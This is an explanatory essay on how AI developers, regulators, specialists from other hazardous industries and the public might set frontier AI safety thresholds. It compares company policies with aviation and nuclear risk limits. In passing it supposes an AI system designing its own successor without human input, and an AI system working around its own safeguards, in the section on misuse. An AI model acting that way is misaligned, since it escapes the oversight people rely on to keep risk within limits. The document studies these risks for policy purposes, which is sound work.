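# How AI experts, specialists from other hazardous industries and the public can set AI safety thresholds together

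## What a safety threshold is and who sets it for AI today

A safety threshold is a point, set in advance, above which an activity needs more safeguards or has to stop. For example, a town might evacuate its riverside streets once the water rises above a painted mark. In artificial intelligence, the term applies mostly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time, and to developers, the companies that train them. Before training a model, a developer might decide not to release it if it can help a beginner make a biological weapon, unless protections that block such help are in place.

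Setting a threshold early has practical advantages. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), argues that safety decisions become ad hoc without thresholds, and that some protections take so long to build that a company has to know beforehand when it will need them. The Forum is an industry body, so this is the developers' view. People are also badly placed to decide how much danger is too much when they have a finished model and are about to launch it.

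Engineers, regulators, companies and the public worked together over a long period to set safety thresholds for nuclear power and aviation. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds. The requirements for setting AI thresholds jointly depend first on the kind of threshold.

### Four kinds of threshold

A risk threshold states the probability and severity of harm that is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites as a model the well-known US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. Risk thresholds are the most direct form of threshold, since harm is what everybody ultimately cares about. They are also the hardest to use for AI, because somebody has to estimate the probability. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers have few past accidents to count, may face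 new kinds of failure, and struggle to model how a system will interact with society.

A capability threshold specifies something a model can do and, usually, the safeguards that become compulsory once it can. OpenAI, for example, requires robust safeguards before it releases a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Capability thresholds have become the most common kind because developers can check them by testing the model. But capability is only a proxy for risk, since the same skill may be more or less dangerous depending on who gets access to the model and what else they need. In Meta's variant, the company lists catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios leading to them, then asks whether its model would uniquely enable any of those scenarios.

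A training compute threshold is a limit set on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's frontier AI law, applies only to developers who use what a California State Assembly analysis calls an extraordinarily high amount of compute. Compute is easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce dangerous capabilities with less of it, and many large models may be harmless. The Forum therefore recommends compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

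A red line marks a capability or behaviour as unacceptable whatever the safeguards. For example, a rule that no AI system may design its own successor without human input would be a red line. California came close to proposing this in November 2026, when an expert group convened by the governor recommended that the state gain the power to cap such "recursive self-improvement", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). People also use the phrase more loosely. Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation non-profit METR, has spoken of red lines beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". By the definition above, that is a capability threshold, because a developer with good enough safeguards could continue. Two parties could easily agree to the same "red line" and later discover that only one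 of them meant a prohibition.

### Three bands of risk

A single threshold splits risks into acceptable and unacceptable, but regulators in older industries often set two thresholds, which create three bands. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 per plant-year is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

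ALARP means that the operator keeps reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. Suppose a plant sits in the middle band, and its engineers could fit a £2 million valve that would prevent £1.5 million worth of harm. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would favour leaving the valve out. Under ALARP the operator has to fit it, because the cost exceeds the gain, but not grossly. If the valve cost £50 million, the operator could reasonably refuse. Where gross disproportion begins is a matter of judgement.

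Crossing the lower line creates a duty to add safeguards, and crossing the upper line means a halt. Some developers' policies have similar levels. Meta, for example, will not release a model that reaches its "high" threshold, and stops development if a model reaches "critical" and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. But these thresholds are defined by capabilities, with no probability of harm attached, so nobody can tell from them which of the three bands a given model falls into.

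An operator in the middle band also needs to show that it has done enough. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone has to define "safe enough" before anyone can make that argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the forms a safety case usually takes for frontier AI. The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the capability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Google DeepMind's policy requires an internal body to approve a safety case before external release of any model that has reached one of its capability thresholds.

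### How large is the risk, and how much is too much?

Setting and applying a safety threshold involves estimating how large a risk is, which depends on evidence, and deciding how much risk is too much, which depends on values. Suppose, again with invented figures, that everyone agrees a new model would raise the yearly chance of an attack killing a thousand people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. One person might favour release because the model could help to cure diseases, while another might oppose it because the people who would die never consented. Further experiments will not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the size of the risk. People who agree on a limit can also disagree about whether the evidence shows that the model exceeds it.

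AI researchers can't answer the evidence question alone. They know how a model was made and how it behaves in tests. To estimate the probability of harm, they also need to know how many people want to carry out such an attack, whether those people could obtain the materials, how often the laboratory work fails, and how quickly a health service would notice. These questions need domain specialists, meaning experts from outside AI, such as biologists, intelligence analysts and epidemiologists. Ziosi and colleagues similarly criticise existing capability thresholds for often leaving out external factors such as the threat landscape. Developers already partly accept the need for outside expertise. For example, xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to build a set of questions for its biology and chemistry tests.

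Technical knowledge gives nobody a special right to decide what risk strangers should bear, and many of the relevant researchers work for companies that profit from releasing AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes that setting risk thresholds will require "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs" among "stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle", which may or may not include the general public. Ziosi and colleagues explicitly include affected members of the public among those who should work on the criteria, along with developers, standards bodies, ethicists and safety engineers.

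Stelling and colleagues observe that a company that states no maximum risk still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses to build or skip, and outsiders then have trouble seeing what that maximum is.

In practice the two questions also overlap. Many developers estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. The estimate depends on that baseline, which might be the world before generative AI, the company's previous model, or whatever competitors already sell. Whoever picks the baseline therefore answers part of the values question, perhaps without noticing. If each company compares its new model with its rivals' latest, every release can appear to add little risk while the total risk rises, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

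### Who sets thresholds now

AI developers mostly set the safety thresholds today. METR proposed published safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

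The commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. Companies should define the thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and explain how they decided on them. They should also explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and the adequacy of the company's framework, so a company that involved none of them could meet this commitment by saying so.

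Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a policy, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six had published nothing of the kind, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices. METR's comparison of the twelve policies gives these figures:

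| Element | Policies with it, of 12 | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only six companies have all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR recorded only whether an element was present, which is an easy test to pass. NVIDIA, for example, is one of the eight because of a reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

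The tally also describes policies as of late 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's. By November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Those are four of the six companies with a full set in METR's table. The Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its reviewers' grades are matters of opinion, but anyone can check the revisions in the companies' published policies.

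Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. One of the researchers had helped devise the framework behind the criteria, and the scores measure written policies, which may differ from what companies do. Still, a company that matched the best of its peers' policies on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the newness of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores.

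Developers sometimes delay training or withhold a model to meet safety standards they set themselves. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused internal training and withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. Its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen security and alignment.

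Governments have so far mostly required companies to have thresholds without specifying what they should be. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing the thresholds they use. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though what counts as a breach remains legally unclear. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but they decide where to set the tiers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, found that the more demanding US state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. At the federal level, safeguards were still voluntary in late November 2026, and Congress had not passed any of the stricter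 bills before it, according to Tam's *United States*.

Pressure to take the decision away from AI companies grew that autumn. California's expert group recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, modelled on nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulators with the power to block training or release where they find the risk unacceptable.

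### The Paris session of February 2025

AI developers and people from older hazardous industries have discussed thresholds face to face at least once, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The session was convened by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, and the AI unit of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, soon after an OECD survey of experts. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists participants from industry (Google DeepMind, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum), civil society (the non-profits Humane Intelligence and SaferAI) and the EU AI Office. It also lists representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries but does not name their organisations.

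Participants disagreed over how far the older industries can serve as a model. Some stressed that frontier AI is new, keeps changing, has little incident data and has countless uses, all of which make a probabilistic limit hard to set. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair answer to the point about novelty, but it does less to address generality, since a reactor has one main purpose and a language model has no fixed set of uses.

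Participants agreed more on what a good threshold needs. They said that a threshold is useful when someone can assess a model against it, and that thresholds inevitably contain value judgements, which a precise-looking probability can hide. They wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to be continuously involved. They noticed that developers' policies had converged on mostly the same dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous AI) and warned that this could be groupthink as well as agreement. Several said it is difficult to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability. They also thought studies with human subjects would be useful, because these can reveal new risks and may help start a conversation with experts outside AI.

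The organisers wrote this summary and attributed no position to anyone by name, so it is hard to tell how widely the participants shared each view. The summary contains no proposed threshold. One of its questions for further work is how to promote "collaboration between AI and non-AI experts in threshold setting" and build consensus. The organisers offered no answer and asked anyone working on the question to get in touch.

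## How nuclear power and aviation set their risk limits

The participants in Paris disagreed about how far nuclear power and aviation can serve as a model for AI. That depends partly on how regulators in those industries set their numerical risk limits and which dangers they chose not to quantify.

### Aviation: one in a billion

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the derivation. British regulators estimated that there was about one severe accident per million flight hours at the time, and that faults in aircraft systems, such as the flight controls, caused roughly 10% of these accidents. They concluded that system faults in a new design should cause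 less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

This total was awkward to use, because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it without analysing all its systems together. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred "failure conditions" that could bring it down, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and gave each an equal share of the total:

1/1,000,000 (severe accidents per flight hour) × 1/10 (share due to systems) × 1/100 (share for each failure condition) = 1/1,000,000,000

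Hydraulics engineers could now check their own design without waiting for everyone else. But nobody had counted the hundred failure conditions. Regulators assumed the number "arbitrarily", according to *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, earlier European guidance with the same derivation. If they had assumed a thousand, the limit would have been ten times stricter.

The risks from an aircraft's different failure conditions also add up. If all the aircraft of one type fly a total of 50 million hours before they retire, a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of occurring in that time. If the type has a hundred such conditions, the fleet would have about five catastrophic failures on average.

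The FAA allows less serious failures to happen more often, by a factor of about a hundred for each step down in severity:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
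| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

"About" leaves some room. For the two most serious classes, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the stated figure.

The FAA adopted the British numbers in 1982. It kept them in its 2024 revision, explaining that aircraft designed using them have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is a better reason to trust the limit than its derivation.

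The number isn't the only reason for the safety record, though. With narrow exceptions, FAA rules forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A manufacturer that calculates a risk of one in a billion can still fail to comply if experience indicates that the problem does occur. The FAA's figures are an aid to engineering judgement about hazards that behave statistically, and the agency says they "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

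Regulators have changed the surrounding rules slowly. In 2006 the FAA asked an advisory group to make the criteria for different aircraft systems consistent, after earlier groups had disagreed about failures that stay hidden until something else breaks. The group reported in 2010. European regulators adopted its recommendations in 2020, and the FAA issued its own rule four years later, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Nearly all the organisations that commented asked the FAA to match the European text more closely, so that manufacturers would not have to meet two sets of requirements for the same aircraft.

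### The American nuclear safety goals

In the 1950s, power reactors had too little operating experience for anyone to estimate the probability of a serious accident. American regulators instead analysed deliberately pessimistic hypothetical accidents and relied on several layers of protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges in its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, that regulators did not directly address how safe was safe enough.

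People proposed numerical limits on nuclear risk before they could calculate whether a plant met them. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested one in 1967. In 1973, staff at the NRC's predecessor suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once per million reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced probabilistic risk assessment, the first method for calculating the risk of a whole plant. The method estimates how often accidents will happen by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to them.

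In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Within two months, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the NRC, recommended numerical safety goals. A presidential commission on the accident also wanted the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better.

The committee published a trial proposal in October 1980. It described choosing the limits as a mainly social and political task, separate from the technical task of calculating risk. For each kind of risk, it proposed an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower level to aim for. Some of its numbers came from a comparison with coal plants, whose pollution killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee proposed that nuclear accidents should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output,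 with a goal of fewer than two.

The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry trade body, proposed that a plant should add no more than 1 in 100,000 to anyone's yearly risk of death, and that regulators should try out the numbers for three years before settling on them.

In 1981 the NRC held two workshops where people from industry, public interest groups and universities discussed ethics, economics and politics as well as engineering. In February 1982 it published a draft policy for public comment. Under the final version of one rule in that draft, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death that an average person near the plant already faces. For example, if accidents of all kinds killed 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, a nuclear plant could add at most 5 in 10 million to its neighbours' annual risk. A parallel rule covers deaths from cancer.

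The 0.1% figure was a judgement, and many industry commenters preferred 1%. The NRC argued that at 0.1% people near a plant would have no special reason to worry about it. It also said that a plant exceeding 0.1% would not necessarily add a significant risk.

The NRC began a two-year trial of a revised version in 1983 and barred its use in licensing during that time. Staff checked a few past regulatory decisions against the goals and found them generally consistent, though the result depended on how they handled the uncertainties. The trial led to some changes. For example, the draft had measured average cancer risk among everyone within 50 miles of a plant, which would have included many people who faced little risk. The final version counts only those within 10 miles, where most of the significant exposure would occur. The NRC issued the final policy in August 1986, seven years after Three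 Mile Island.

Engineers still found the limit on deaths hard to use. To show that a plant meets it, they have to calculate how often the core will be damaged, how much radiation will escape and how many people it will reach, and the uncertainty grows at each step. The NRC therefore looked for limits on the earlier steps. Its drafts had included a core-melt figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but it dropped this from the final policy. In 1990 the commissioners brought back a similar figure for core damage as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

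Staff also tried to define a "large release" of radiation that should happen less than once per million reactor-years. They gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would be far stricter than the limits on deaths it was meant to represent. Instead, they used the benchmark that containment should fail in no more than one in ten accidents that damage the core. Combined with the benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, this allows one core-damage accident with failed containment per 100,000 reactor-years.

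According to the NRC history, the commissioners decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain for these figures to serve as licensing standards. They told staff to use the figures to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough. So a reactor does not automatically have to shut down because someone calculates a risk above the benchmark. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four older industries, contradicts this history by stating that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate a core-damage risk below 1 in 10,000.

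The commissioners had good reason to be cautious. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), analysts originally calculated that the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, a plant with the same reactor design and owner. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two. The group is a long-standing critic of nuclear regulation and chose striking examples, but such a large revision suggests that much of the original difference came from the modelling.

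### The British limits on tolerable risk

In Britain, explicit limits came out of a planning dispute. The Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build Sizewell B, a type of reactor new to the country, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield held a public inquiry from January 1983 to March 1985 (Statewatch, *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*, 1987), and his report covered the risks from the plant and criticism of the safety criteria.

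Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, which then oversaw nuclear safety, publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public is tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive (1988) quotes his view that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and that people lacked the information to understand how risk was evaluated.

The process was so slow that the Chernobyl accident happened before it finished. In February 1987 an MP complained in Parliament that Layfield's report of more than 3,000 pages did not mention the accident, which happened a year after the inquiry closed (Hansard, 1987). That December a minister promised a discussion document on tolerable risk for the new year (Hansard, 1987). The Executive published it in 1988, five years after the inquiry opened, and revised it in 1992. In the meantime it gave evidence on tolerable risk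 to the next big reactor inquiry, at Hinkley Point in Somerset, as a minister confirmed (Hansard, 1989).

The result was the system of three bands, with the ALARP duty in the middle one. Accounts of the limits use different units. Ziosi and colleagues give them as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 per plant-year, but Layfield had asked for tolerable levels of "individual and social risk", and these two limits apply to one person's chance of being killed in a year. The choice of unit can change which band a plant falls in. If a plant has a serious accident once in 10,000 years, and a neighbour would die in one such accident out of a hundred, the neighbour's yearly risk is 1 in 1,000,000, at the edge of the broadly acceptable band. Applying the limits to the plant's accidents instead would place the same plant at the edge of the unacceptable band.

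British regulators rely less on numbers than these limits suggest. Behrens and Özcan note that regulators judge each site individually, based on the operator's argument that it has met the ALARP duty. The lower limit has still influenced design. According to EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, a document on a newer reactor for Britain, the project adopted design objectives equivalent to the broadly acceptable level, which is well below the highest risk regulators would tolerate.

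### Do such limits carry over to AI?

The lack of accident data is a serious obstacle to copying aviation, whose regulators began with a known accident rate, but less of an obstacle to copying the NRC. The 0.1% rule compares the risk from a reactor with the risks its neighbours already face, so the NRC could set it using ordinary death statistics, without knowing how often reactors melt down. A government could similarly decide today that AI may add no more than some small fraction to a citizen's yearly risk of death. The missing data would matter when someone had to show that a particular model stayed below the limit.

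Nuclear engineers had a partial substitute for accident data, because they could divide a meltdown into failures of pumps, valves and power supplies, and many of those parts had track records. AI researchers can also divide a scenario such as a biological attack into steps, but a language model has no separate components with known failure rates, and for most of the steps that people would carry out, nobody has data on how often they succeed.

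People who favour the analogy, including some in Paris, reply that nuclear power was also new when its limits were first discussed. They are partly right, since Farmer proposed his limit eight years before anyone could calculate the risk of a whole plant. But the NRC adopted its goals only after such calculations were possible and a reactor had partly melted, and even then it kept them out of licensing. The history therefore supports proposing a provisional figure early and testing it against real decisions, but gives much less support to writing a figure into law straight away.

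Aviation's method also depends on a fairly complete list of the ways an aircraft can fail. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, because users keep finding new things to do with it. Aviation regulators have handled smaller versions of this problem without a probability limit. Emergency evacuations vary so much that regulators could not work out how likely the relevant equipment failures were. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* exempts evacuation equipment from the usual numerical test and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, as software often is, the FAA accepts evidence of a disciplined development process, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

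A capability threshold with compulsory safeguards works similarly, since the developer must add protections without first calculating a probability. But regulators know from long experience which design features help people escape a burning aircraft, and nobody has comparable experience with safeguards on AI models.

Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem for the analogy. The FAA leaves sabotage out of its analysis of external events. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, but it promised to keep that risk very low by other means. AI developers' thresholds, however, are largely about deliberate harm from chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

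Calculated failure rates are less reliable when someone causes the failures deliberately. If two independent safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, both fail together once in a million. But an attacker who has learned to defeat the first may already know how to defeat the second, and will choose a moment when both are weak. The same goes for an AI system that works around its own safeguards. Experts may still produce useful estimates of these risks, but a numerical limit on misuse would go beyond what the FAA or the NRC attempted, so its supporters can't cite either agency's limits as proof that it works.

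AI also lacks a clear worst case. In aviation, the harm from a failure rarely extends far beyond one aircraft and the people near it, and the FAA puts every failure that kills two or more people in the same top class. Limits on individual risk also don't reflect how many people could die at once. Suppose an AI system had a 1 in 2,000,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's risk would fall within Britain's broadly acceptable band, but few people would accept an expected toll of about 4,000 deaths a year and a worst case of human extinction.

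Nuclear experts knew about this gap. The American advisory committee's 1980 proposal gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, but the NRC's final numerical objectives did not. The committee had pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective does not account for how many people are affected. The objectives also cover only deaths, not contaminated land or economic damage. A limit for AI would need a separate part for harm to society as a whole, and probably another for events that cause damage but kill nobody, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's banks.

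Another difference is that AI developers release new models every few months, whereas the NRC took seven years to agree on its goals and another seven to make them usable. This difference in speed is a stronger reason not to copy the NRC's procedure than not to have a risk limit. The one-in-a-billion figure has stayed in use from Concorde to aircraft that computers help to fly, because it is defined by harm, not by a particular technology. A threshold based on a specific capability or test is likely to need revision much sooner.

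### Do AI thresholds weaken established practice?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that AI thresholds weaken established safety practice. In their view, AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced the methods and terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones and taken over decisions about acceptable harm that should be made democratically.

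The comparison by Behrens and Özcan supports much of this. They find that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, companies have to demonstrate that their products meet the standard, and outside inspectors check. AI developers mostly do all three themselves. Aviation and AI also differ in how they handle missing evidence. When an aircraft maker cannot validate an assumption that matters to safety, the FAA expects it to add caution to the design or analysis, or to prove that the conclusion holds anyway. For a new kind of system, the maker can relax that caution once it has data from service. An AI developer that finds no dangerous capability in its tests can usually release the model, even if the tests were weak.

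The best reply is that AI thresholds have mostly filled a gap, because no regulator had set a risk limit for general-purpose models that developers could weaken. Established practice also relies less on numbers than its reputation suggests, as the rules on evacuation equipment and complex software show, so a threshold without a probability is consistent with it. On this view, today's thresholds resemble the early nuclear proposals, which were crude but gave people something to test and improve.

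This reply works for a chatbot or a coding assistant, but not when a company puts the same model into an aircraft, a power station or a weapon, where strict limits already exist and a looser AI threshold would lower the standard. It also doesn't justify companies setting their own limits. The early nuclear proposals included one from an industry body, but the NRC weighed it against others, heard from the public and made the decision itself.

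## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The NRC's 0.1% rule was a judgement, and a risk limit for AI would be one too. Whoever sets that limit needs reasons that others can examine, and the authority to decide on behalf of the people who would bear the risk.

### Four ways to justify a limit

A regulator can look at which risks people already take, ask people which risks they would accept, weigh costs against benefits, or borrow a limit from another industry.

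In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring how much risk people accept from their behaviour. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. From accident statistics he estimated that, for a similar benefit, people tolerate about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. By that reasoning, the limit on catastrophic AI risk should be far lower than the risk people accept from skiing, because hardly anybody exposed to AI risk has chosen it.

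People's behaviour is a poor guide to which risks they find acceptable, though. If a nurse drives to work because no bus runs at night, that doesn't show that the nurse finds the death rate on that road acceptable. Behaviour also can't reveal people's preferences about a danger they have never heard of or can't avoid.

In a study published in 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered existing risks too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already struck an acceptable balance.

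Surveys are an imperfect way to find out how much risk people would accept, because respondents can demand near-perfect safety without giving up anything to get it. Few of them have a settled view on whether a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 is acceptable and 1 in 100,000 is not.

Cost-benefit analysis makes the trade-off between risk and economic benefit explicit, but few regulators have used it systematically to set a limit, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Maritime regulators are an exception. They calculated the economic benefit per death in aviation, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. To illustrate with invented figures, if airlines earned £10 billion for every passenger killed, a type of ship that earns £1 billion a year could cause at most one death every ten years.

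Revenue would be a bad measure of AI's benefits because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, it may not reflect the value of scientific advances. The analyst also has to put a value on a life, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and judge whether it is worse to block a safe model or release a dangerous one. Two honest analysts could easily reach very different limits. Totals can also hide who bears the harm. American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

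Most regulators seem to have copied a limit from another industry or country. Copying is quick, and may explain why many use the same limit for one person's risk of death, 1 in 1,000,000 a year. But they agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite British criteria for transporting dangerous substances, under which a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident killing 1,000 people is unacceptable. Under Swiss criteria for fixed installations and tunnels, the limit for such an accident is 1 in a billion. A government looking for a precedent for AI could therefore choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000. It would also be adopting a judgement about the benefits of tunnels or chemical transport, which may have little to do with the benefits of AI.

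A risk limit borrowed from another industry can allow too much risk if regulators overlook which hazards it covers. American rules for rocket launches used to limit the risk from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, but later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. If a regulator applied that combined limit separately to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, it would permit about three times as much total risk as the combined limit allows.

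A regulator also has to decide whether one accident that kills a thousand people is worse than a thousand accidents that kill one person each. Dutch nuclear regulators think it is. For every tenfold increase in the number of deaths, they require the accident to be a hundred times less likely. If they cared only about the average number of deaths, a factor of ten would be enough. A similar rule for AI could cover the mass-casualty events that a limit on individual risk misses.

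### Scientists estimate, an accountable body decides

In many fields, scientists estimate the size of a risk and a body that answers to the public decides how much is acceptable. In 1983 the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body unrelated to the NRC, recommended that federal agencies keep these tasks clearly distinct. The distinction makes it harder for officials to pressure scientists for a convenient estimate, or for scientists to present a policy preference as a measurement.

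Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose the same division of labour for AI. A public authority would set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which the system must work. Engineers would then test the system statistically, without needing to see inside it, and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system would pass if that bound fell below the authority's limit. Levy and Perl demonstrate the method on an autonomous braking system, where the definition of failure is fairly clear. But they exclude deliberate attacks, so the method would miss much of what frontier AI thresholds are meant to prevent.

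Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limit, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm may fall on outsiders. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want government, academia and civil society to share the decision. They describe Google's 2025 report that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google itself had set the threshold, judged whether the model had passed it and chosen the response.

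In 1996 another National Research Council committee argued in *Understanding Risk* that science and values can't be cleanly separated, because analysts make value judgements before they measure anything. In a standard example, accidental deaths per million tons of coal mined in the United States fell between 1950 and 1970, while deaths per thousand miners rose. An analyst who reports only deaths per ton has made a value judgement by choosing the measure that matters more to coal buyers than to miners.

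People who assess AI face similar choices. They might count deaths, financial losses or the number of people newly able to attempt an attack, and a different model might look worst on each measure. Levy and Perl's proposal has this problem too, because the authority has to specify the conditions of use and can hardly do so without technical advice.

The 1996 committee wanted affected people to take part from the beginning, when analysts decide which harms to study, and again as results raise new questions. This is slower than giving a minister a finished estimate, but a regulator can still divide responsibility clearly by consulting the public about what to measure, leaving the measuring to scientists, and taking responsibility for the limit.

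### The OECD survey of AI experts

AI experts gave their views on who should decide in an OECD survey that preceded the Paris session. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI policy experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024, but only 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

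| Who should set thresholds? | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The panels would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. Participants disagreed more strongly with letting companies set thresholds alone than with any other statement in the survey, although that option is the closest to current practice. They also disliked leaving companies in charge temporarily, which is roughly what happens if governments wait for the science to improve.

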